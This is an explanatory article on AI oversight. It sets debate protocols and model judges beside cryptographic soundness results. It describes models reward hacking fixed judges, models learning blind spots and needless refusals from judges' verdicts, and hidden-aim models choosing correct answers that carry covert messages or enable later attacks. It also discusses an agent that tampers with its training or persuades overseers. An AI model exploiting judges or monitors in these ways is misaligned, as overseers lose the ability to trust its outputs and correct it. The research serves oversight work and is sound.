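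The argument fails if one error can be fatal, because Z is then 1 and ρ is everything at stake. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in a million would still give about a 63% chance of at least one error in a million actions. Online training corrects a behaviour only after it has happened, which is too late here. It also no longer controls the error rate, because a model that behaves well until the one occasion that matters gives it nothing to correct beforehand.

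Buhl and colleagues suggest applying something like online training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, and generating many candidates to reduce the loss further. They expect this to help with drift and only partly with fatal errors. They also hope that people err less often when more is at stake, but offer no evidence for this. In the online discussion, a member of the team agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the case, particularly because the agent might tamper with the training or persuade people to relax the arrangements. In the paper, Buhl and colleagues describe the argument as not strong with current techniques.

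### Harm from choices among correct answers

Soundness limits how often a judge accepts a false claim, but a model can do harm across many sessions without making one. If a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list, thousands of versions are correct, and a model with a hidden aim can choose the one that suits it. The judge is right to accept a correct version each time, so none of these acceptances counts as an error in the composition proof.

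In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the exploitable search problem. Their examples are correct code that makes later attacks easier, and answers that hide messages for the model to use later. If the model can choose freely among 1,024 equally good answers, each choice can carry 10 bits, and a hundred answers can carry 1,000 bits. The model can pursue one aim across all sessions without any contact between them, because each session runs the same weights. Buhl and colleagues leave this gap open, saying in a footnote that debating the agent's actions as well as its final paper would reduce the risk only somewhat.

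One response is to make the model choose at random among the good answers, so that a hidden aim cannot influence which one it picks. Some reinforcement learning methods already reward randomness, but Pfau and Irving doubt that these would suffice. Finding the ideal random policy is usually intractable, and a model that falls short of it can increase its randomness in ways that don't hinder a hidden aim, such as varying the names of variables. Another technique, from complexity theory, is to accept only solutions that a randomly chosen hash function maps to zero. However, there is no efficient way to search for such solutions when the hash is long enough to cover the thousands of bits of free choice in a large program.

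They propose a game instead. Bob chooses a classifier, hidden from Alice, that marks some answers as evil. Alice then gives her answer. If the classifier doesn't mark it, she wins. If it does, Bob wins provided he can produce an unmarked answer that scores about as well. Suppose there are four equally good programs and Bob can mark one. If Alice always submits the same program, Bob will learn to mark it and win every time. If she chooses at random, he wins only a quarter of the time.

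If computing power is unlimited and the visible score rates each answer as simply good or bad, the only equilibrium has Alice choosing uniformly among all high-scoring answers. Pfau and Irving also assume that every harmful answer has a harmless one nearby with a similar score, as it would if the harm came from a small, removable flaw. At least half of Alice's answers are then harmless, the same result an ideal random policy would give. The game may have an advantage over such a policy because Bob's classifiers can be short written prompts, such as a demand that the solution draw on a particular paper. Few short prompts describe an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice gains nothing from that sort of variety.

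Making each answer harmless half the time helps more against some kinds of harm than others. If sabotage requires twenty answers in a row to lean the same way, and each independently does so with probability 1/2, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If each harmful answer does damage on its own, half the expected damage remains. If one harmful answer is enough to be fatal, at least one fatal answer among the twenty is still very likely.

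A commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved model worse, because Bob could use a classifier that marks harmless answers, and Alice would have to be harmful some of the time to avoid being predictable. Defenders of the game first replied that an ideal random policy would almost always give harmless answers, so an Alice who was always harmless would already be close to equilibrium. The commenter answered that this relies on the ideal policy that the small set of classifiers was supposed to replace. The defenders then argued that very few classifiers concern safety, so against a harmless Alice Bob would mostly mark features that don't matter. Against an Alice with a hidden aim, he would choose classifiers that conflict with it, which would make it hard for her to pursue the same aim across tasks. They conceded that keeping the total probability of harm low would need a very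 strong assumption, and doubted that it holds for backdoors in code. The more modest goal of preventing many answers from serving one hidden aim seemed within reach to them.

The same commenter preferred to penalise the model for departing from what a careful person would have written next, which discourages strange choices directly. This penalty needs a steady supply of human continuations, and the defence replied that it would hold the model back once the model's abilities exceeded those of the people writing them. The two sides also disagreed about sound advice that leaves out something the researchers have overlooked. The commenter considered this ordinary underperformance, because a judge comparing two answers would prefer the one that mentions the missing point. The defence thought that a judge who sees only one step of a long project could still miss the omission.

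Neither side had experimental results for the game. The game's defenders proposed a test in which a model is trained to write code with security holes, then the model is trained on the game to measure how quickly the rate of holes returns to normal.

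## One judge reused while provers learn from its verdicts

The proof that other sessions don't help a cheating prover relies on her being able to play the verifier in every session but one. She can't do this if the verifier holds a secret. Sessions with him may teach her something she could not have worked out alone, and his verdicts can be enough to reveal the secret. A protocol that is sound in a first session can therefore fail in a later one.

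### Ten checked positions out of a thousand

Suppose a prover supports each claim with a list of 1,000 entries, and the verifier has time to check only ten. He chooses ten positions at random, keeps them secret and uses the same ten in every session. The prover puts one false entry at position 1 in her first session, at position 2 in her second, and so on. The verifier rejects only when the false entry is at a position he checks. After 1,000 sessions he has caught her ten times, and she knows all ten positions. She can then put false entries at the other 990 in every later session, and he will always accept.

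She can find the ten positions sooner by lying at many positions at once. An acceptance rules out the whole group, and after a rejection she can halve the group and try again. There are about 2⁷⁸ ways to choose ten positions from 1,000, and she learns at most one bit from each verdict, so no strategy can guarantee finding them in fewer than 78 sessions. An efficient search takes fewer than 90. If the verifier explains each rejection by pointing to a false entry, ten sessions are enough.

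If he instead draws ten new positions each time, after she has fixed her list, he does the same amount of checking but his earlier verdicts no longer help her. Lying at 100 positions then succeeds with probability about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and lying at 990 succeeds less than once in 10²³ attempts.

### Verifiers with a secret key

Cryptographers sometimes give the verifier a lasting secret because the protocol then needs fewer messages. Micali and Reyzin study protocols in which the verifier publishes a key before any session begins and keeps a matching secret key. They distinguish four levels of soundness, which differ in what the prover may do. Under one-time soundness, she gets a single attempt at each claim, and under sequential soundness she can try the same claim again. Under concurrent soundness she can interleave sessions, and under resettable soundness she can also restart the verifier.

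To prove that each level is stronger than the one before, they take a sound protocol and add a few messages that weaken it. In one example, the verifier's secret key includes the key s of a pseudorandom function F. The prover starts a session on a claim x by sending a string. If the string equals Fₛ(x), the verifier accepts at once. Otherwise he sends her Fₛ(x) and the original protocol continues. On her first attempt at a false claim she would have to guess the value, but on her second attempt at the same claim she can send back the value he gave her, and he will accept.

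In another example, the verifier uses his secret key to sign messages. He signs any message the prover sends, then sends her a random message M′ and accepts if she returns his signature on it. A prover who runs her sessions one after another can't return that signature, because M′ is new each time. If she has two sessions open, she can receive M′ in one, ask him to sign it in the other, and return the signature. This is the same relay attack that extracted the secret from the keyed prover, except that the attacker is now the prover and she gets a false claim accepted.

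Micali and Reyzin also give a three-message protocol that has the first weakness without any artificial addition. Prover and verifier each contribute a string, and the two strings together determine which proofs will pass. The verifier's string depends only on his key and the claim, so a prover who tries the same claim a second time already knows his string and can choose her own so that a false proof passes. Protocols of this type need at least one more message for concurrent soundness. Micali and Reyzin announced a four-message protocol with sequential soundness, but retracted the theorem about ten years later, after Alessandra Scafuro and Ivan Visconti pointed out a difficulty in the proof.

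One-time soundness is enough when the verifier can refuse a second attempt, for instance by keeping a list of claims that failed. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the developer samples many answers to the same question and rewards the ones the judge accepts.

### How a rejection reveals the key

*Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) describes how a client with little computing power (the verifier) can outsource a function to a worker who may cheat (the prover). After a one-time setup that takes about as much computation as evaluating the function once, the verifier can check each answer in time proportional to the answer's length.

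The scheme builds on Andrew Yao's garbled circuits. The verifier assigns two random strings to every wire of the circuit that computes the function, one for 0 and one for 1. He then encrypts the gates so that someone who holds one string for each input wire can work out one string for each output wire. The prover returns the output strings, and he looks them up among the strings he assigned. If she skipped the computation, she would have to guess them.

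A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, because a prover who had the strings for two inputs could combine them. In Gennaro et al.'s protocol, the verifier therefore encrypts the input strings under a new key each time, using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The prover evaluates the circuit on the encrypted strings and returns encrypted output strings.

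Suppose that the answer is a single bit, the output strings are 128 bits long, and the prover learns each verdict. Working inside the encryption, she computes the correct output string and tests its first bit. If the bit is 0, her computation returns the string, and if it is 1, it returns garbage. She can't see which she has sent, but she can infer it from whether the verifier accepts. By testing a different bit each time, she learns the whole string for 0 after 128 verdicts on inputs whose answer is 0, and the string for 1 after 128 verdicts on inputs whose answer is 1. She can then encrypt whichever string she likes, and the verifier will accept either answer to any question.

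Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, note that schemes of this kind are sound only as long as a cheating prover does not learn of a rejection. In their similar scheme, the verifier computes the answers to some test inputs in advance, mixes those inputs with copies of the real input, and encrypts everything so that the prover can't tell them apart. The verifier accepts if the answers to the tests are right and the answers to the copies agree. To cheat, the prover must be wrong on every copy and right on every test. With ten of each, guessing succeeds about once in 185,000 attempts.

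These test inputs are like the ten secret positions, because a prover who learns which ones they are can answer them correctly and lie about the rest. Chung and colleagues let the verifier reuse the test inputs by adding another layer of encryption, which hides the questions from the prover while she answers them and leaves the verdict as her only source of information.

### A fixed judge's blind spots

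A model judge that stays the same throughout training resembles the verifier with ten fixed positions. It accepts some wrong answers, and the reward shows when the model being trained has produced one. The model doesn't need to understand what it has found, because reinforcement learning makes any rewarded answer more likely. Training could exploit a human judge with fixed habits in the same way, but a developer can ask a model judge for far more verdicts.

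The comparison is limited because a cryptographic verifier can replace its random secret, but drawing new random numbers for each session doesn't remove a judge's blind spot. The blind spot comes from the judge's training, and the developer usually doesn't know where it is.

A judge with a blind spot was also never sound in the strict sense, because a prover's first attempt could be a false answer that the judge accepts. The scheme of Gennaro and colleagues, by contrast, is sound in its first session, and the prover breaks it using information from later ones. Training a model on a judge's verdicts makes the error rate that testers measured unreliable, because it moves the model towards answers that the judge gets wrong.

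Statisticians have studied how quickly a fixed test becomes unreliable in this way. A data analyst often sets aside n examples, called a holdout set, to check conclusions drawn from other data. She can use it to answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n if she chooses them all beforehand, but if each question depends on earlier answers, she may fit chance features of the holdout.

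For example, suppose the holdout consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and she submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and sees each set's score. She flips all the answers in every set that scores below half, then takes a majority vote on each question. Her final answers will score about 79% on the holdout, although she knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. With only 100 sets, she would reach about 60%.

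*The reusable holdout* (Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how to slow this down. Its method reveals the holdout's result only when it differs noticeably from the result on the training data, and adds a little noise. A holdout of n examples can then withstand on the order of n² questions that overfit, compared with about n when raw scores are released. For 1,000 examples, that means roughly a million questions instead of roughly a thousand, although the constants depend on how accurate the answers have to be. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) proved that no efficient method can do much better if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

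These results apply directly when developers tune a judge against a small set of human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt on 15 directories of code until the judge agreed exactly with the human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, the judge agreed 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

They apply less directly to a model trained against the judge. The theory considers a worst-case analyst, and a training algorithm may search much less effectively. The theory also deals with sampling error, whereas a blind spot is a systematic error that noise does not correct. If a developer flips each verdict with probability 1/4, the difference in reward between two kinds of answer halves, and the model needs about four times as many verdicts both to find a flaw and to learn the task.

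### Experiments with a fixed judge

Researchers knew well before 2025 that a model optimised against an imperfect reward can raise the reward while its real performance falls. Newer experiments use language models as judges and measure how far the verdicts drift from the truth, how many verdicts the drift takes, and whether what the model learns transfers to new questions.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. When judging, the model did not see the correct answers, which Zhou kept for a separate check. Over training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the verdicts did not become inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

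Since the model and the judge were the same system, the judge could change during training. Zhou therefore also applied the original, frozen judge to wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and cleanly written, but their arithmetic was wrong.

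The size of the gap depends on how often the model is right. If a is its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of right answers it rejects, then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)·f − a·m ≤ 1 − a

At an accuracy of 20%, the gap can reach 0.8, and Zhou measured 0.74. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that stopped the model from reasoning at length. When the models could reason, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 0.09 to 0.13. On a set of factual questions with 89% accuracy, there was no inflation. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where overseers most need a reliable judge.

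Giving the judge the correct answer does not always solve the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a model that began producing short answers with no reasoning. A 72-billion-parameter judge consistently rewarded these answers even though it had a reference solution for comparison.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked how long such a collapse takes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven fixed judges. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and rewards each one relative to the others. The judges were known to accept some of 14 kinds of worthless answer. Before this training, the model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on a few examples of each kind.

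Each run lasted 300 steps and used 76,800 verdicts. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw, meaning that the share of worthless answers of one kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five percentage points. Before this happened, the judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 answers of that kind, or 0.3% to 1% of the run's verdicts. In the three runs without the fine-tuning examples, the model did not learn to exploit a flaw.

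In all 12 runs, the model first exploited the flaw with the greatest "exposure", the rate at which the model produced that kind of answer times the rate at which the judge accepted it. The flaw with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only 6 runs. In the main runs, the model exploited no flaw that started with fewer than 1.92 rewarded answers per step. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93.3% in one of three.

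Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group, and on a hard problem a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts. Each such acceptance affected the model about 2.6 times as much as one on an easy problem. The results come from one small model and 14 kinds of answer the researchers already knew about, and a stronger model might find others.

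*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tests whether a model that learns the judge's mistakes on one set of claims can use them on another. It reports 814 training runs in which models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that question and mostly did not apply it to other questions. The researchers tested this with a grader that accepted wrong answers according to a hash of the question and answer, so its mistakes followed no pattern a model could recognise. The grader would accept about 35% of wrong answers by chance. After training, it accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions.

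This resembles the example from Micali and Reyzin in which a verifier reveals Fₛ(x). The prover learns something that helps her only when she tries the same claim again. The ten fixed positions are worse because they are the same for every claim. A judge's blind spot does the most damage if it depends on something the model can recognise in a new question or in its own answer, such as the answer's length. In Yue and Vance's experiments, graders that rewarded long answers made the models' answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

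When a judge rejects correct answers to some questions of one type, the model can learn to refuse other questions of that type. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model then refused 98% of 187 questions about such capitals that it had not seen in training, although it had known the answers. In a grader that let the researchers set those 12 verdicts by hand, changing only the verdicts moved the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The model still knew the capitals, since it gave 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". This is a failure of completeness, because the judge rejects true claims, but it shows that 12 verdicts among 750 questions can teach a model a rule about the judge. The model may also apply that rule more widely than the judge does. The larger model refused 62–95% of the former-state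 capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

### What it costs to protect a reused judge

Keeping the verdicts secret protects the scheme of Gennaro and colleagues completely, but a developer who trains a model on a judge's verdicts cannot withhold them, because they are the reward. The developer can withhold the results of a second check that never enters the reward, like Zhou's. This check still leaks a little information whenever someone acts on it, for instance by stopping a run or choosing between two versions of a model. A hundred yes-or-no decisions reveal at most 100 bits, far less than 76,800 rewards could, although 78 bits would be enough in the example with the ten positions. The developer must also keep the check out of the model's reach. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that runs in which the system found the answer key scored 100% on all six test suites, while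 clean runs scored 35.3% to 88.9%. Secrecy is harder still once a model is in use, because an agent can see when a monitor blocks its action.

Cryptographers can also let the prover see the verdicts and replace the secret after each rejection. Chung and colleagues made this practical by having the verifier outsource most of the setup too, which requires a four-message exchange. In a further version, the verifier keeps several keys ready and prepares new ones in the background during ordinary sessions. This works if rejections are rare, as they are when they come from occasional hardware faults, but in training they are common. The vulnerable judges in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues initially accepted only 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems. At that rate, with 256 answers per step, replacing the judge after each rejection would require about 200 new judges per step.

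A developer could replace the judge before any flaw has been rewarded often enough for the model to learn to exploit it. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the earliest exploitation came after 234 rewarded answers, so at two such rewards per step it might take about 100 steps. But these rewards become more frequent as the model learns, and the model keeps its habits when the judge changes, so the rewards keep adding up if the new judge has the same flaw. Zhou found that judges from other model families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training than before, so a replacement may share the old judge's flaws.

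Patching the judge helps only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of worthless answer. In two runs, the rule blocked the kind the judge accepted most often, but the model exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, it blocked the flaw the model had exploited, and the model moved on to another after delays of 10 and 20 steps. Retraining can remove a whole class of known flaws, and the judges retrained in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* resisted the worthless answers the paper had identified. Kirchner and colleagues retrain their verifier every round for the same reason. Each new judge needs fresh labelled examples, and developers have to keep some of them out of the tuning to test it.

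New randomness is easy to generate but protects only the choice of which verdicts to inspect. An overseer could have people check a random 1% of verdicts. In a run like those of Lyu and colleagues, that is 768 checks, or about 13 hours at a minute each. If the judge rewards 234 worthless answers before the model begins to exploit it, there is a 90% chance that the 768 checks will include at least one of them. A person would recognise these answers at a glance, but might miss the neatly written errors that Zhou's model produced.

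Zhou found that it was more effective to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to assess. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when its prompt only told it to recompute the solution, and 1.2% when it had to commit first. When this method supplied the reward, the rate stayed at zero throughout training. Each verdict now depends on a solution that the model being trained cannot influence. If the judge accepts only exact matches, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so f cannot exceed its own error rate. In Zhou's experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems, whereas the model was producing answers without room to reason. The bound offers little protection on tasks that the judge cannot solve, which are the tasks scalable oversight is meant for.

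Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein (2011), in *Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs*, keep a secret key but design their schemes so that rejections do not weaken security, relying on a new and stronger assumption. The remaining option is a verifier with no secret key. The scheme in *How to Delegate and Verify in Public* lets anyone check the results with a public key, and security requires that the worker cannot cheat even if she knows that key.

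A developer can't prove anything similar about a neural-network judge, but can search it for flaws before training starts. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of the answers in one run, to measure how often the model gave each kind of worthless answer. They combined these frequencies with the judge's acceptance rates to predict which flaw the model would exploit. In six further runs, each seeded with two kinds of worthless answer, they recorded their predictions beforehand and correctly predicted both the flaw and the range of steps in which exploitation began. The method covers only flaws someone has thought to look for, and it predicts only the first one the model will exploit. Four runs were seeded so that the model gave one kind of answer more often while the judge accepted the other more readily. In three of them, the second flaw had replaced the first by step 300.

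## Repeating a check to reduce its error

An overseer who doubts a verdict can run the check again. If one session accepts a false claim with probability 1/2, and the verifier accepts only when all k copies of the session accept, the error should fall to 2⁻ᵏ, provided the copies fail independently. Across k sessions on different claims, by contrast, the chances of error add up, which gives the bound k·s, where s is the error probability of one session. In some cryptographic protocols, a cheating prover can make the copies fail together. The judges in an oversight scheme may also fail together, even if no one causes it deliberately.

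### When parallel repetition works

Sequential repetition lowers the soundness error exponentially in both proofs and arguments, but k copies take k times as many rounds. Parallel repetition runs the copies in lockstep, so the number of rounds stays the same and only the message length and the two parties' work grow. Chen and colleagues use parallel repetition for one component of their single-prover protocols, running k copies of a constant-error proof to reduce the error to 2⁻ᵏ.

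Parallel repetition always reduces the error of an interactive proof because, roughly speaking, a prover with unlimited computing power could compute alone anything she gets from the other copies. In an argument, the prover's computing power is limited, so the other copies might give her something she could not compute herself. Cryptographers seem to have assumed that repetition worked for arguments too, until Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor constructed four-message arguments in which it does not reduce the error at all (*Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, 1997). They also proved that it does reduce the error in arguments with up to three messages.

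### How a cheating prover ties the copies together

Haitner (2009) illustrates the attack in a lecture with a guessing game played with safes, or sealed envelopes. In practice an envelope is a commitment, a string that hides a bit and that the sender can later open in only one way. The game has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a random bit b and sends it in a sealed envelope.
2. The prover sends back a sealed envelope of her own.
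3. The verifier opens his envelope.
4. The prover opens hers, and the verifier accepts if the two bits match.

The verifier rejects any copy of his own envelope, and the envelopes must be of a kind that nobody can turn into a related envelope without opening it. The prover must then choose her bit without knowing b, so she wins half the time. A prover with unlimited computing power could read b through the seal, so the game is an argument, not a proof. A designer can build the game into a real protocol by having the verifier also accept anyone who shows him a witness, so that only a prover with a false claim has to guess.

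Now suppose the verifier runs two copies in parallel, with bits b₁ and b₂. The prover sends the envelope from copy 2 as her own in copy 1, and vice versa. Neither copy receives its own envelope back, and because the copies are independent, neither checks what the other has sent. When the verifier opens both envelopes, the prover relays the openings in the same way. Each copy then compares b₁ with b₂, so both accept if the bits are equal and both reject if they differ. The prover wins both copies with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, although she knew neither bit when she sent her envelopes.

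Each copy on its own still accepts with probability 1/2, so the bound k·s holds. The relay changes only how the outcomes are related, and it needs both sessions to be open at once. If the copies ran one after the other, copy 1 would end before copy 2's envelope existed, and the error would be 1/4.

Running more copies than the designer planned for reduces the error. Against ten copies of this game, the prover can pair them up and win all ten about once in 32 attempts, compared with once in 1,024 if they were independent. But for any fixed k, a designer can build a protocol whose error doesn't fall when it is repeated k times. One way is to have the prover send k − 1 envelopes and the verifier accept if the bits in all k envelopes add up to an even number. The prover gives each copy the envelopes of all the others, so either every copy accepts or none does. The messages in such a protocol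 get longer as k grows. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2012) removes this limitation with a single eight-round argument whose error stays above a constant for any polynomial number of copies.

Repetition does reduce the error of arguments in which the verifier sends only public coin tosses. Proofs of this turn a prover who wins all k copies too often into one who wins a single session too often. As in the proof of the bound k·s, the new prover connects one copy to the real verifier and plays the others herself. Before each message, she rehearses several continuations and picks a message after which the copies tend to accept. To rehearse, she has to make up the real verifier's future messages. She can do this by tossing coins if his messages are coin tosses, but if he is going to open an envelope, she would have to open it before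 he does.

A small change can rescue the other arguments. Haitner, in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument*, showed how to modify any argument slightly, at little cost to its soundness, so that repetition lowers the error again. The modified verifier sometimes stops at random and accepts, and once he has stopped there is nothing left to rehearse. (With two provers who cannot communicate, repetition also works, but the error can fall more slowly than multiplication suggests.)

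### Twenty-one judges and one mistake

The natural way to repeat a check in AI oversight is to have several judges rule on one debate, or to hold several debates on one question, and follow the majority. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, because 21 judges who are each wrong 10% of the time would all accept a true claim only about 11% of the time. A majority of them is wrong about 1.4 times in a million if their errors are independent. If a common cause makes them always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single judge.

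Even partial dependence between judges can make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose 1% of questions contain something that misleads every judge, and on the rest the judges err independently, with each judge still wrong on 10% of all questions. The majority is then wrong on 1% of questions, about 7,000 times as often as if all errors were independent, and increasing the number of judges to 200 would not lower that rate.

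An unreviewed forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, uses standard statistics to work out the limits. If any two votes have correlation c, then for the purpose of averaging, k votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/c. The 21 judges in the example have a correlation of about 0.09, so they are worth about seven and no number of them is worth more than eleven. Even this flatters them, since a majority of seven independent judges would be wrong only 0.3% of the time. If an overseer knows only the error rate p of one vote and the correlation c, then a large majority could be wrong with probability up to

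c·p(1 − p) / (c·p(1 − p) + (1/2 − p)²)

With p = 10% and c = 0.01, this is about one question in 180, however many judges vote.

According to the post, testing each judge separately cannot detect the problem. Testing them together on 1,000 questions with known answers can, because the judges in the example would all be wrong together about ten times, which would almost never happen if they were independent. But an overseer can run this test only where the answers are known.

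This correlation has a different cause from the one in the envelope game, where the copies toss independent coins and fail together only because the prover relays messages between them. Judges may share an error before anyone attacks, because people may have the same education and misconceptions, and copies of one model have the same weights. If those model copies use no randomness, 21 of them reading one transcript will all give the same verdict.

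The cryptographic remedies, asking the judges one after another or giving them fresh public coins, therefore don't help, because they don't correct a misconception the judges share. The relay attack is of little use against an ordinary debate judge, who reads a transcript and rules on it without sending sealed messages that he later opens. A dishonest debater can more simply choose arguments that all the judges are likely to get wrong. Training a debater on the judges' verdicts can also lead it to such arguments, as it does with a single fixed judge.

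Repetition still helps with errors caused by chance in the protocol itself, such as which part of an argument a debate happens to examine. Twenty-one debates that follow different branches end in different questions, and a judge who is wrong about one may be right about the others. Repetition helps most when a single debate is unlikely to reach the flaw.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In a recursive debate, Alice splits a claim into subclaims, Bob picks one he believes is false, and they continue with that one. This can fail when Alice makes an obfuscated argument, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had come up in experiments. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and claims that no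 range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but to find it he would have to factor x, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that being infeasible.

Bob can still choose subclaims at random. If every claim has ten subclaims, the debate has six levels, and there is one flaw at the bottom, he has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it in each debate. Repetition works in principle because each debate uses new random choices, but he would need about a million debates to find the flaw, as many as there are branches in the argument.

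Prover–estimator debate, the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that has Bob assign probabilities instead of finding the flaw, reduces this cost. Alice first states her answer, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true. She earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability agrees with her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
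2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. Each time, a trusted random draw marks the subclaim true or false with that probability, and Bob can take the earlier draws into account.
3. An agreed rule combines the draws into an outcome for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. Alice gains if the outcome differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
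5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the next round is about that one.

In the last round a human judgment replaces the outcome of the draws. If the rounds count down from d to 0, Alice's reward in round k is

rᵏ · a · (outcome − p)

where p is Bob's probability, a is −1, 0 or 1 for too high, about right or too low, and r is a number below 1. Bob's payoff is the opposite. The stakes rise as k falls, so a contradiction that Alice exposes late outweighs everything she lost before.

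Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob doesn't need to find it. He gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, then adjusts his later probabilities so that exactly one of the ten draws always comes out false. The combined outcome therefore always agrees with his estimate for the main claim. Alice can pick a subclaim that is probably true, but his estimate for it is off by only 0.1, and her reward is proportional to that error. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01.

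A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and the claim needs all ten, he can still give each a 90% chance and say that the claim is false, and she can show only that he is off by 0.1 on each. An observer cannot tell this case from the previous one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if shifting the probability of each subclaim by at most ε shifts the probability of the combined outcome by at most ρε, for a ρ fixed in advance. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10, since a shift of 0.1 in each can lower the probability of the outcome from 1 to 0.

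The first version of this theorem contained an error about correlation. Its definition limited how much each subclaim's probability could shift given the answers to earlier subclaims. If each of ten subclaims keeps at least a 90% chance of being true whatever came before, all ten are true at least about 35% of the time. Bob's strategy gives each subclaim a 90% chance overall, but his draws depend on each other in a way that means all ten are never true together. The corrected definition covers this strategy because it limits shifts in the overall probabilities.

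Stability matters for completeness but not for soundness. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she will lose, which makes the protocol less useful but does not lead it to accept false claims. However, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, and the estimates used to defeat her depend on her strategy.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to make an argument stable. In place of each human judgment, the debaters ask s other questions that bear on the same point and take the majority answer. Each answer has to be correct with probability very close to 1, even given all the other answers. The number of questions, s, grows exponentially with the depth of the argument and can be on the order of a thousand for ten levels. The researchers caution that asking people more questions cannot establish this independence, which requires knowing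 where the evidence comes from, for instance that two studies used different data. Wrongly assuming independence is a safety problem, because if the answers share a cause, the majority may be answering a different question from the original one. The vote of the 21 judges has the same weakness, but here it recurs at every point where the argument rests on human judgment.

### Rejecting arguments that hang on one detail

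In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) add a rule that Alice loses outright if her argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts. Suppose she claims that most published papers on a topic support an assumption. If she says two thirds of them do when at most half do, she has described at least a sixth of all the papers falsely. Bob can check a random paper from her two thirds and catch her with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one false description could reverse the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new rule lets him object that the argument is too sensitive instead.

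To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each answer i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 and minimises

ρ = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

on the condition that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This minimum, the fractional block sensitivity, is 4 for the two-thirds claim and 50 for the claim about 50 of 99. Researchers in query complexity already used it, and it is equivalent to the corrected stability condition. If ρ is above the agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim with probability tᵢ/ρ, which hits a false one with probability at least 1/ρ if the claim above it is false.

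A single debate with d levels catches a false claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch the lie with 99% probability. If every claim had 99 subclaims, the complete argument would have about 9.5 billion end points. Bob does not need to know which subclaim is false. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins, whatever Bob does.

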